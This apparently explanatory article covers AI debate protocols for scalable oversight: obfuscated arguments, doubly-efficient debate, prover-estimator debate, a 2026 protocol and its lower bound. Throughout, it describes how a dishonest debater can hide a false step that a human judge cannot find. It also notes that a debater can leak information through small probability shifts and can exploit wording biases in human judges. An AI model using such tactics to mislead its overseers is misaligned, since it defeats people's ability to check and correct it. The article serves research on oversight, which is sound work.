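If k of an argument's final claims are false, Bob has a chance of about k/qᵈ of exposing the flaw. Barnes and colleagues give a counting example. Suppose both debaters know the population of a town and can count the residents of a single street, but can only estimate the populations of the districts in between. Alice overstates the total by 8 and spreads the excess over the town's 1,024 streets. Bob can't tell which district's figure is wrong, because each is so close to his own estimate. It takes ten halvings to reach a single street, and at most eight streets have a wrong count, so Bob's chance of exposing the lie is less than 1%.

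Barnes and Christiano do not believe the prime-number lie would defeat a real debate. Bob can give a short proof that his test works, and he may convince the judge that an error in it would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. They worried more about the physics arguments because the honest arguments were also long and complicated.

### Why more rounds or a better judge do not help

The 2018 theorem assumes that the honest debater always finds a winning reply. In the prime-number debate, Bob has a winning reply in every round, which is to choose the interval that contains the factor. But if he could do this reliably, he could factor x. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to debaters with limited computing power.

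Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA. MA contains the problems for which a polynomial-time judge who may toss coins can check a complete written proof. Most theorists think MA is no larger than NP, so the debaters add little to what the judge could check by reading. The original hope was that the debaters would need to unpack only a small part of an enormous argument.

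*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 forum post, shows how much extra work this creates. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that let it answer a question in a few steps, each of which would take a person many steps to follow. Suppose Alice's answer has 1,000 steps, and each one expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. If Bob can identify the wrong step, Alice expands only that one, and they handle about 2,000 steps in total. If he can't, she has to expand every step, for a total of a million.

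A better judge would not help, because the judge in these examples already decides every final claim correctly. In the prime-number debate, deciding the final claim takes a single division. The judge reaches the wrong verdict because Bob has led the debate to a true claim. A judge who could find the factor would not make this mistake, but would not need a debate either.

Each extra round of debate makes the flaw harder to find, because it multiplies the number of final claims by q. Better rules can't avoid this growth in difficulty if the protocol treats human judgement as an oracle. A lower bound in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) implies that, for an argument in which every part must be true, the number of questions needed to find a flaw with reasonable probability grows in proportion to qᵈ.

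Giving Bob more computing power helps when he needs only a little more to find the flaw. In a comment on the 2024 post, a researcher gives the example of a debate over the best item of some kind. Alice may offer the best one she has found so far, knowing that more work would find a better one, and Bob can win by searching longer. With factoring, even a search a thousand times as long will usually find nothing.

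### Factoring in late 2026

The prime-number example depends on factoring being hard, and AI has recently helped to make it easier. In September 2026 Weis published, in *RSA-896*, the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. On 1 December the record-tracking website *Is RSA broken?* listed the 2,048-bit number RSA-2048 as still unfactored, and estimated that factoring it would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896 did. Four days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the affected systems. Experts quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) disagreed about whether RSA, the encryption system that depends on factoring, was among them. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare,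 advised people to assume that it was, while the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda thought RSA might be fine as a stopgap.

Obfuscated arguments would still be possible if there were a fast way to factor numbers. The liar only needs a case where both debaters know that something exists but finding it is hard. In the general form that Barnes and colleagues give, the honest debater has an indirect argument that some string of 0s and 1s has a certain property. The liar divides all the possible strings into groups and claims that no group contains a string with that property.

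Another example uses hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. There are more possible files than codes, so some files must share a code, but with a good hash function nobody can find two that do. A liar could divide all pairs of files into groups and falsely claim that no group contains a pair that shares a code. The physics puzzles did not involve cryptography.

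### Simple repairs and the true arguments they reject

If the judge rejects every argument that might be obfuscated, Bob wins whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere. This rule stops the prime-number lie, but a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint about any long true argument. For example, suppose a candidate has won an election by one vote, based on counts from 10,000 polling stations. Each count matters, so Bob only has to say that one of them is wrong for the judge to reject a correct result.

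Asking debaters for probabilities doesn't solve this. If an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up, the debaters' estimates for a final claim were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

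A large majority in the same election would survive a few wrong counts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of tolerance in a later protocol, but the protocol still rejects true arguments that small errors could overturn.

Demanding smaller steps makes each one easier to judge but increases their number, and in the prime-number example the final steps are already simple divisions. The demand would also exclude much of what experts know. As Barnes and Christiano point out, experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they can't write down, in a reasonable time, an argument a layperson could check step by step. A doctor who recognises a rash after seeing hundreds of similar ones may be right without having such an argument.

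Penalising complexity can favour the liar. "There is no factor between 2 and the square root of x" is a short argument, whereas proving that the fast test works takes some number theory. If the penalty instead depends on the argument's length with every step expanded, Alice's lie is penalised heavily, but so is a correct count of the primes below a large number, or any other long calculation that debate was supposed to let a judge check. Honest debaters may also have to give longer arguments than the ones that convinced them, because they must spell out their shortcuts for the judge. For the same reason, the judge can't insist on hearing only the reasoning that actually led a debater to the conclusion.

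If both debaters write out their whole arguments beforehand, each can quote the unsupported parts of the other's. This works only for arguments short enough to write out.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. Bob chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy says no when Bob knows the answer is yes, he has shown that Alice claims knowledge she doesn't have. For this to work, Bob must be able to make up questions whose answers he knows, and the copy must be unable to tell them from real ones.

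This is possible for factoring but not for every hard problem. In bitcoin mining, miners search for an input whose hash meets a strict condition, such as starting with a long row of zeros. Producing an example with a known solution is as hard as solving the puzzle. A reader of the post pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know". One of the researchers replied that this would count against Alice only if Bob's made-up questions were about as hard as the real ones, and that the researchers did not yet know how to state that condition usefully.

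## Debate with the whole argument written out

The liar in the prime-number debate makes claims about divisions that nobody has carried out. Doubly-efficient debate prevents this by making one debater write out every step of the argument before the other replies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. It is called doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only polynomial time, little more than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less.

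### Following instructions

The debaters argue about what happens when someone follows a given set of instructions, some of which call for human judgement. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and gives an AI system this plan:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and drop any study with a clear flaw in its methods.
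3. Combine the results using a standard statistical model.
4. Measure how much the studies differ, and look for the reasons.

Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so the plan uses the oracle to answer that question. The oracle can also stand for other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings.

Alice argues that the plan leads to "yes", and Bob argues that it leads to "no". Alice carries out the plan and writes a full record, including the passages that justify keeping or dropping each study. Where the plan calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say. Bob then names one step that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier lines it depends on. If the step involves human judgement, the judge also asks a person. Bob wins if the step is wrong, and otherwise Alice wins.

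Suppose Alice reviews 400 studies and excludes one for lacking a control group when it had one. Bob points to that step, a person reads the passage, and Alice loses without anyone having to read her other 399 decisions.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, her record must contain a wrong step, because correct steps lead to the correct answer. Bob can find it by following the instructions himself and comparing his record with hers. He has to name that exact step, since the judge takes the earlier lines as given and would accept a later step that follows correctly from the mistake. If the record is correct, every accusation fails. The honest debater therefore always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

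### The theorems

In the table, T is the number of steps in the run, S is the memory it uses, and l is the length of a question put to a person. The entries leave out constant factors, except for the single human judgement in the first two rows. K measures how sensitive the result is to small errors and matters only when people's answers vary.

| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements | Honest debater wins |
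|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, halving | T log T | S log T | At most 1 | Always |
| Fixed answers, full record | T log T | l log T | At most 1 | Always |
| Random answers, full record | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² | At least 3/5 of the time |

The first version uses the halving method from the 2018 proof, but here the whole run is short enough for Bob to carry out himself, so he can always tell which half contains the error. The judge reads one snapshot of the memory per round, so a run of a million steps takes about 20 snapshots.

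With the full record, the judge can go straight to the step Bob names. The log T factor comes from keeping track of positions in the record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later found that a judge may need to read only about 20 bits of a debate, but this is a different measure. For that result, they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power and left open how many questions people would have to answer.

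### When people disagree

People may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so the third version treats each answer as random, as if the judge asked a randomly chosen person. Alice now claims that following the instructions would lead to "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. The theorem covers only questions for which the true probability of "yes" is above two-thirds or below one-third, so it excludes those where both answers are fairly likely.

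The debaters build the record one entry at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is "yes". For example, she may say that three-quarters of people would call a certain study flawed.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and, if the total is 1 or more, subtract 1.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the entry is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
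4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.

If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.55, their sum is 1.17, which becomes 0.17. This is less than 0.75, so the record lists the study as flawed. The result is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 as long as one debater picks a number at random and the other picks without seeing it. To ensure this, the protocol asks a separate copy of each debater for its number. Alice therefore can't choose the random events to suit her, which she could do when simulating the weather under the 2018 protocol.

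If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts the final entry as the answer. If he stops it, the judge asks many randomly chosen people the disputed question. Bob wins if the share who say "yes" differs from Alice's probability by at least 1/(4d), where d is 150K, rounded up.

### Small errors that add up

Bob can only estimate the true probabilities, so he can't catch very small errors. Alice could shift every probability slightly in her favour, and over a long run these shifts might change the answer.

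How much errors in the answers matter depends on the instructions for combining those answers. Suppose 1,000 people each answer a yes-or-no question, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly. The expected share of "yes" answers changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if the instructions are to determine whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, a single error reverses the result, and the recorded result is right only about 57% of the time.

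The theorem therefore requires the instructions to be K-Lipschitz. If M is the set of instructions, x the input, O the real oracle and O′ any other oracle, this means that

|Pr[M says yes with O] − Pr[M says yes with O′]| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)

The condition must hold for every input x. K is about 1 for picking one person at random and reporting their answer, and about 1,000 for the odd-or-even question. For a run of T steps, K is at most proportional to T.

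Alice's small shifts have the same effect as replacing the real population with one whose answers are slightly different. The proof shows that Bob will almost certainly stop the debate before any difference reaches 1/d, so the shifts change the probability of "yes" by at most K/d, or 1/150. If the true probability is at most 1/3, a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most

1/3 + 1/150 + 6/100 = 2/5

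The last term covers sampling errors by Bob and the judge. By similar reasoning, an honest Alice has at least a 3/5 chance of winning. Taking the majority result of about 130 independent debates raises the chance of a correct verdict to 99%.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a proof of this result in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The proof uses different constants and counts only questions to the oracle as running time. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can use the small shifts to leak information while still winning.

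The random version allows for disagreement but not for shared mistakes. If three-quarters of people wrongly think a study is flawed, an honest debater has to give 75% as the correct entry. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) offers single-prover protocols for runs whose result still holds when a small share of the answers are wrong.

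### What "constant" human effort means

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope developers could train a model to write long contracts while showing people only a few sentences of each. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the run, but it may still be very large.

To settle a dispute, the judge collects 192 × d² × log 100 answers. Holland and colleagues give the same formula as the original paper, whose proof works only if the logarithm is natural. With K = 1, d is 150, and the number of answers is

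192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

With K = 10, it is about 2 billion. By contrast, the version with fixed answers needs at most one.

The judge needs so many answers because the test must detect a difference of 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. The proof also uses a loose estimate of sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, gives the same assurance with about 3.3 million answers. Even so, a caffeine review with 800 judgement calls would take far less work if people made all 800 themselves.

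The protocol saves human effort only when the run contains millions of judgement calls and K is small. A dishonest Bob can force a poll in any debate by objecting to something. This human effort is needed during training, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend developers to use the trained system without human judges. A user of that system trusts Alice's answer as long as Bob raises no objection.

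The proof also requires a lot of work from the honest debater, which simulates 192 × d² × log(100T) human answers at each step. For a run of 800 steps with K = 1, that is about 49 million answers per step and 39 billion in total. A model that could state the probabilities of these answers directly would not need to sample, but the proof would require its figures to be within 1/1,200 of the true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may assume too much about how well AI systems can predict human judgement, and ask whether approximate predictions could be enough.

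### Why the liar can no longer hide the flaw

Suppose the debaters must use the fast test to decide whether RSA-2048 is prime. The record then consists of about 2,000 rounds of squaring a number and taking a remainder. If Alice changes a result to make the number look prime, Bob finds the change by running the test himself. If the debaters must instead try every possible factor, Alice would have to write out about 10³⁰⁸ divisions, which is impossible. She can't shorten the list by claiming that a whole interval contains no factor, because a person can't judge that claim in a single step.

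The same reasoning applies to any other task the theorem covers. A lie has to appear in a line that a person could judge. Bob has enough time to check every line, so he doesn't have to guess where the flaw is.

In another version, Alice proposes the plan instead of the researcher and justifies each part of it. The instructions are then to check that every part of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and to carry out the plan. The guarantees and the work required stay essentially the same, but the theorem assumes that an honest Alice already has a good plan, so it doesn't count the work of finding one. If she can't find one, the verdict is "no", even when a good plan exists.

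### Tasks without a usable record

The protocol requires one debater to write out a complete argument that people could check by reading all of it. Debate then reduces how much they read.

In principle, Alice could record every multiplication inside a neural network as it answers a question, and Bob could check the arithmetic. This would show that the network gave that answer, but not that the answer was true, because the individual multiplications are not reasons a person could assess.

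Some arguments, such as a proof of a forced win at noughts and crosses on a very large board, are too long for any real debater to write out in full, although two unlimited debaters can settle the question. This is why *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes doubly-efficient debate as solving a more limited class of problems.

Other tasks depend on skills that a model has learned from an enormous number of examples. A model may translate a sentence correctly because of patterns across millions of pages, and a justification that a person could check might have to cite a large part of those pages. If the model needs 1,000 steps, and a justification that people can check needs 1,000³, the written argument has a billion steps. Cubic growth is still polynomial, but the theorem guarantees only that the debaters' work is roughly proportional to the billion steps, not to the original 1,000.

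Expanding only the step that Bob disputes would shorten the record, but it would allow obfuscated arguments again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed such arguments as a problem for future work in their conference slides, and later took up the problem with prover-estimator debate.

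## Debate restricted to arguments that tolerate small errors

An obfuscated argument can reach a false conclusion with only one false step among thousands. If a conclusion would still hold with a few false steps, a dishonest argument about it must contain many, and Bob has a fair chance of finding one at random. Two protocols rely on this. Prover-estimator debate appeared in 2025, and its designers corrected it in July 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published by Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen in October 2026, describes a simpler protocol.

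### Measuring an argument's tolerance

Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Both debaters agree that it is justified if most of the 99 published papers on the question are sound and support it. Alice lists the papers that she says meet both conditions.

- If she lists 66 papers and her claim is false, at least 17 of them must be wrong, because 50 papers make a majority. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has a chance of 17/66, about 1 in 4, of picking a wrong one.
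- If she lists only 50, a single wrong paper is enough to make the claim false. Bob's chance may be as low as 1 in 50.
- If the claim needs every one of n steps to hold, as in a mathematical proof, Bob's chance may be as low as 1 in n.

The stability parameter ρ is the inverse of this worst-case chance, so a lower ρ means the argument tolerates errors better. It is about 4 for a two-thirds majority (66/17 here, and 4 when there are very many papers), 50 for the bare majority, and n for the chain.

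The same number, ρ, limits how fast errors grow. If each paper has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong, even if the errors occur together. With a two-thirds majority, the worst case is that all the papers are right 96% of the time, and about a quarter of the listed papers are wrong at once in the other 4%.

Picking uniformly is a poor strategy when some parts matter more than others. Suppose the claim also needs a certain dataset to be genuine. The dataset is then one of 67 parts, and Bob would seldom check it. He does better by giving each part i a weight tᵢ. Every set of parts whose reversal would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob makes the overall sum as small as he can:

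ρ = minimum of Σ tᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over each such set

Here the dataset gets weight 1 and each listed paper gets 1/17, so ρ is about 4.9. Bob picks each part with probability proportional to its weight, so he checks the dataset about 20% of the time.

Complexity theorists call this quantity fractional block sensitivity, where a block is a set of parts whose reversal reverses the conclusion. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) gives another definition, which spreads as much weight as possible over the blocks while keeping the total weight of the blocks containing any one part to at most 1. Tal proved that the two definitions agree, according to *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026). *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) describes a verifier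 that reads each bit of a string with a probability equal to its weight and rejects if any bit it reads differs from what it expects. Robust computations, which *How to Avoid Debate* uses with a single prover, are a special case in which equal weights are enough.

### A round of prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol in which Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, not which step is false.

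Alice begins by answering the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or a "no", and Alice gets a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims, and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, says how they settle it.
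3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. A random draw turns each one into a "yes" or a "no", and his next probability may depend on the draws so far.
4. The rule combines the draws into a verdict on the current claim. If Alice said "too low", she gains the verdict (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she gains the reverse, and if she said "about right", nothing.
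5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

After d rounds of splitting, a person judges the last claim, and that judgement replaces the verdict in step 4. The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum.

Suppose the claim is true and rests on a majority of three sound papers, but Bob gives it only a 30% chance. Alice says this is too low. If Bob now gives each paper a 100% chance of being right, the verdict is "yes" and Alice gains 0.7 times the weight of the round. To avoid that loss, Bob has to make the majority fail 70% of the time. He can do this with the least error by treating two of the three papers, chosen at random, as wrong in 70% of cases. Each paper then has a 53% chance of being right. This is consistent with his 30% for the claim, but it is 47 percentage points too low for every paper, and Alice can pick any of them for the next round.

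Bob's error fell from 70 points to 47, a factor of 1.5. This equals ρ for three sound papers under majority vote, and it is the largest factor by which he can reduce his error in a round without incurring a penalty.

### The mistake in the first version

The 2025 version of the proof required ρ to be below 1. Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrated this with an argument in which 90% belief in each subclaim should produce 95% belief in the main claim. Large majorities behave this way when errors are independent, but Bob can choose errors that coincide. If he says there is a 10% chance that all the subclaims are wrong together, belief in each subclaim and in the main claim is 90%.

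The first definition kept errors from coinciding by limiting Bob's error on each subclaim after every series of earlier draws, including very rare ones. If errors can coincide, no argument can have a ρ below 1, because Bob can always choose a set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if they were all wrong, and assign a small probability to that happening.

In the corrected proof, ρ can be 1 or more. Alice computes the overall probability that Bob's answers imply for each subclaim and picks the subclaim whose implied probability is furthest from the truth. Each round multiplies the rewards by ρ. The proof identifies stability with fractional block sensitivity.

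The correction also weakens the 2025 recipe for making an argument stable, which was to support each human judgement with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority. The extra evidence protects against independent mistakes by human judges, but it doesn't help anyone find a false step in a chain. A chain of ten steps has ρ = 10. If 99 pieces of evidence support each step, a liar with one false step needs at least 50 false pieces, all under that step. Bob then has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the false step and about a 1 in 2 chance of picking a false piece under it, so ρ rises to 19.8.

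### Why honesty pays

If Bob starts with a complete lie, his error is 100 points. In three rounds of splitting with ρ = 4, he can reduce it without penalty to 25, then 6.25, then about 1.6 points, which is 1/64 of the original error. His penalty from the human judgement is then 1/64 of its weight.

If all rounds had equal weight, this would be a net gain for Bob, because his lie made Alice lose the whole opening reward. The protocol therefore makes each round worth ρ times as much as the one before.

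| Stage | Weight | Smallest error Bob can carry into it unpunished |
|---|---|---|
| Opening reward | 1/256 | 1 |
| First split | 1/64 | 1 |
| Second split | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Third split | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Human judgement | 1 | 1/64 |

At every stage after the first, weight times error is 1/64. Whether Bob gives up his lie at once or maintains it to the end, he gains 1/256 from it and loses at least 1/64. His best reply to an honest Alice is therefore to be honest, and she then earns exactly the opening reward. In general, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which is 1/256 here. This holds against any Bob, however strong, for every question on which her argument is stable and she can answer all her own subclaims.

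### Why a lie earns almost nothing

Suppose Alice's claim is false and she splits it into 100 parts, exactly one of which is false. Neither debater knows which. In ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess, and he would nearly always guess wrong.

Here Bob gives the main claim 0% and adjusts his probabilities so that each series of draws contains exactly one false part, in a random position. The verdict is then always "no", as he predicted. Each part has a 99% chance of being true overall. If Alice picks one and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. She also gains nothing on average if she says it is too high. Bob's probabilities accurately reflect his uncertainty, and Alice knows no more than he does.

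The general proof shows that Bob needs only probabilities against which Alice can't find a profitable bet, not the true answers. Computer scientists call such probabilities indistinguishable from the truth for Alice. The proof constructs them by starting with equal probabilities for all 2^q combinations of answers. Whenever Alice has a bet that wins on average, it adjusts the probabilities to remove most of her advantage, and it bounds the number of adjustments. Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment uses the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him some other way.

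For every strategy of Alice's there is then a Bob who keeps her average payoff below

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that Bob can make smaller by computing more. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an Alice who is right about 60% of questions earns at most 0.6/256 + η, against at least 1/256 for an honest Alice with stable arguments.

The cost of this Bob is proportional to

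q × 2^(2q) × n × d²/η²

calls to Alice's strategy, where n is the length of the question in bits. (The detailed proof has 2^(3q), because Bob writes out the probability of every combination.) With five parts per split, 2^(2q) is 1,024. With 99 parts it is about 4 × 10⁵⁹, so the protocol suits only arguments that split into a handful of parts at a time. The margin is expensive too. To keep η at a tenth of 1/256 with five parts and three rounds, the formula gives about 300 billion calls for each bit of the question. This is an upper bound with the constant left out, and a trained model might do the same job with much less. On the other hand, the cost depends on Alice's own strategy rather than on the difficulty of the subclaims, so she gains nothing by choosing subclaims that nobody can solve.

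The bound on lies holds even if the argument isn't stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If Alice has no tolerant argument for a true answer, she can't earn the honest payoff, and developers can see from her low average payoff that training has failed.

A second theorem concerns Stackelberg equilibria, where training should end up. In these equilibria, a leader commits to a strategy knowing that the follower will give the best reply. If Alice leads, she answers more than 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly at any such equilibrium, or more than 96% if ε is 1%. The conditions are strict. With an honest payoff of 1/256, stable arguments with subclaims that Alice can answer must exist for all but about one question in 100,000, and Alice's average payoff must be within about 0.00002 of the maximum she could get.

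Prover-estimator debate also requires Bob to know roughly what Alice knows, so it allows a large gap between the judge and the debaters but not between the debaters themselves. A forum reader asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same set of heuristics, as two copies of one model would have. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, he expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

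### The October 2026 protocol

Li and colleagues removed the probability estimates. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but now gives her own answer to each. Bob must either show that the argument is too sensitive or pick a subclaim for the next round.

1. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims and answers all of them. Her answers must lead to the answer she gave for the claim itself, or she loses.
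2. Bob calculates ρ for her split. If it exceeds a limit fixed in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, in proportion to the weights tᵢ, and the debate continues with Alice's answer to it.
4. After d rounds, a person answers the last question. Alice wins if her answer agrees.

With a limit of 4, Alice may rely on 66 supporting papers out of 99 but not on 50.

To see why this works, suppose that Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong. Her answers to the subclaims lead to that wrong answer, whereas the correct ones would lead to the right answer. So her mistakes form a set whose reversal reverses the conclusion, and that set has a weight of at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks one of her mistakes with a probability of at least 1/ρ, and the next round again begins with a wrong answer. The chance that a false claim leads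 to a false answer in every round, down to the person, is at least

(1/ρ)ᵈ = ρ⁻ᵈ

An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject an answer. When ρ = 4 and d = 3, one run exposes a lie with a probability of only 1/64, so the debaters repeat the debate. The probability that N runs all fail to expose the lie is at most (63/64)ᴺ, which falls below 1% at N = 293. People then answer at most 293 of the full argument's 99³ = 970,299 final questions.

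The advantage depends heavily on ρ. All three arguments in the table have three levels with 99 parts each.

| Kind of argument at every level | ρ | Guaranteed chance of exposing a lie in one run | Runs for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds majority | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| 50 supporting papers out of 99 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| Every part must hold | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

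Checking every final question in the chain once would take less work. Even tolerant arguments need many runs when they are deep. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, 99% detection takes about 4.8 million runs.

Bob only has to understand how the parts combine, not which of Alice's answers are wrong. For a majority vote, this is a short calculation that an ordinary program could do, so this protocol, unlike the earlier one, doesn't need Bob to be as capable as Alice. For a complicated rule, the calculation may be hard, since up to 2^q sets of parts could reverse the conclusion.

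One of the two assumptions that limit the guarantee is that people can recognise a valid split. In the example, someone has to agree that a majority of sound papers settles the question. Li and colleagues let the combining rule reject any split whose validity is hard to verify, and a debater who proposes one loses. People must be able to recognise valid splits at every level, including the top ones, where the claims are furthest from anything a person can judge.

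The protocol tolerates false subclaims, but it also requires people to answer the final questions correctly. If they answer 1% of these questions wrongly at random, an honest Alice gets through 293 runs without a loss only about 5% of the time. Developers could instead compare loss rates, since a liar would lose about 2.5% of runs and an honest debater 1%. Telling these rates apart with 99% confidence takes around 1,500 runs, and the comparison only works if the human mistakes are independent.

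Mistakes that people share are worse than independent ones. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people always find positively worded claims probable. Alice, who chooses the subclaims, could phrase them to exploit this bias. Irving answered that such a bias can spoil the result even if people check every branch of the argument instead of using debate to shorten the work. He called this a big issue and pointed out that people like to be optimistic about whether new safety schemes will work.

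### Two kinds of guarantee

In the October 2026 protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is a debater's best choice whatever the opponent does. Bob can follow the same sampling procedure against every Alice. In prover-estimator debate, for each Alice there is a Bob who does well against her, but a Bob who does well against one lying strategy may fail against another.

| | Prover-estimator debate | October 2026 protocol |
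|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Give probabilities that Alice can't beat | Calculate weights and pick a part |
| What Bob needs | Alice's knowledge and more computing power | The rule for combining the parts |
| Parts per split | A handful | Many, if the rule is simple |
| Honest play is best | When Bob has adapted to Alice | Whatever the opponent does |
| Lies fail | On average over many questions | On every question, after enough runs |

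The difference matters for training because, under a Stackelberg guarantee, each change in Alice can make Bob's strategy out of date, and she may earn rewards for lies until he catches up. The usual remedy is to update Bob several times for each update of Alice. If a guarantee holds only on average, the remaining errors can also all fall on one type of question, perhaps the most important type.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debate with small language models. The models debated whether a given answer to a reading-comprehension question was right, and a larger model stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. After up to 100 iterations with a model of one billion parameters, the estimator's accuracy was still around 60% with no upward trend, and the prover had barely changed.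 In a sample debate between three-billion-parameter models, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%. An eight-billion-parameter version took four days for 120 iterations and did no better.

Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work at equilibrium don't necessarily produce anything models can learn. They consider the failure structural, but their experiment can't rule out that it happened because the models were weak and could hardly split a claim sensibly. They also trained the estimator directly on the larger model's verdicts about subclaims, which developers wouldn't have if the subclaims were too hard to judge. The debates were shallow and contained no hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test whether the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments.

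### The limit for human judgement as a black box

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better with the same information. Suppose that every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and that all the final questions are different. Then anyone who wants to reach the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − ε must ask people at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

questions. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and 99% reliability, this is 63, compared with 293 in the protocol. The two figures grow in the same way as ρ and d increase, so only a constant factor is left to gain.

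The bound holds even if an honest Bob works with the judge, both see the entire argument, and they can talk to Alice as much as they like. In the proof, a checker can ask m questions. Among the sets of final answers whose reversal would change the conclusion, there is at least one that the checker asks about with probability at most m/ρᵈ. If human judgement differed on exactly that set, the right verdict would flip, but the checker would usually see the same answers as before. Gilmer and colleagues' earlier work on combining functions leads to the same growth when the final questions are independent.

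This argument treats human judgement as an oracle whose answers could follow any pattern. But real judgements are related to one another. Someone who considers one study flawed will probably object to another with the same design, and a protocol might exploit such regularities. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress on debate requires relaxing the black-box assumption. The classical theorems for a single prover show how much a judge can gain from looking inside a computation, but looking inside human judgement would mean something like reading its code, which they consider implausible. They leave open whether a milder relaxation would help, or whether Bob could use the limits on Alice's computing power.

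### Does this solve the problem of obfuscated arguments?

Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she did not think it should substantially change people's views on whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts, and she found the paper's claim to avoid obfuscation a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her comment. The post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

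Her reason is that the problem was to accept honest arguments as well as reject obfuscated ones, and that the protocol still doesn't usefully reward a long honest argument that depends on every step. She later added that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020.

Jacob Pfau, a researcher on debate, asked whether this was too harsh. He said the theorem should be important news to the many people who knew about the problem but might not have realised that it threatens only the acceptance of true answers. Barnes replied that she had always understood the problem that way. They disagree more about what readers already believed than about the theorem.

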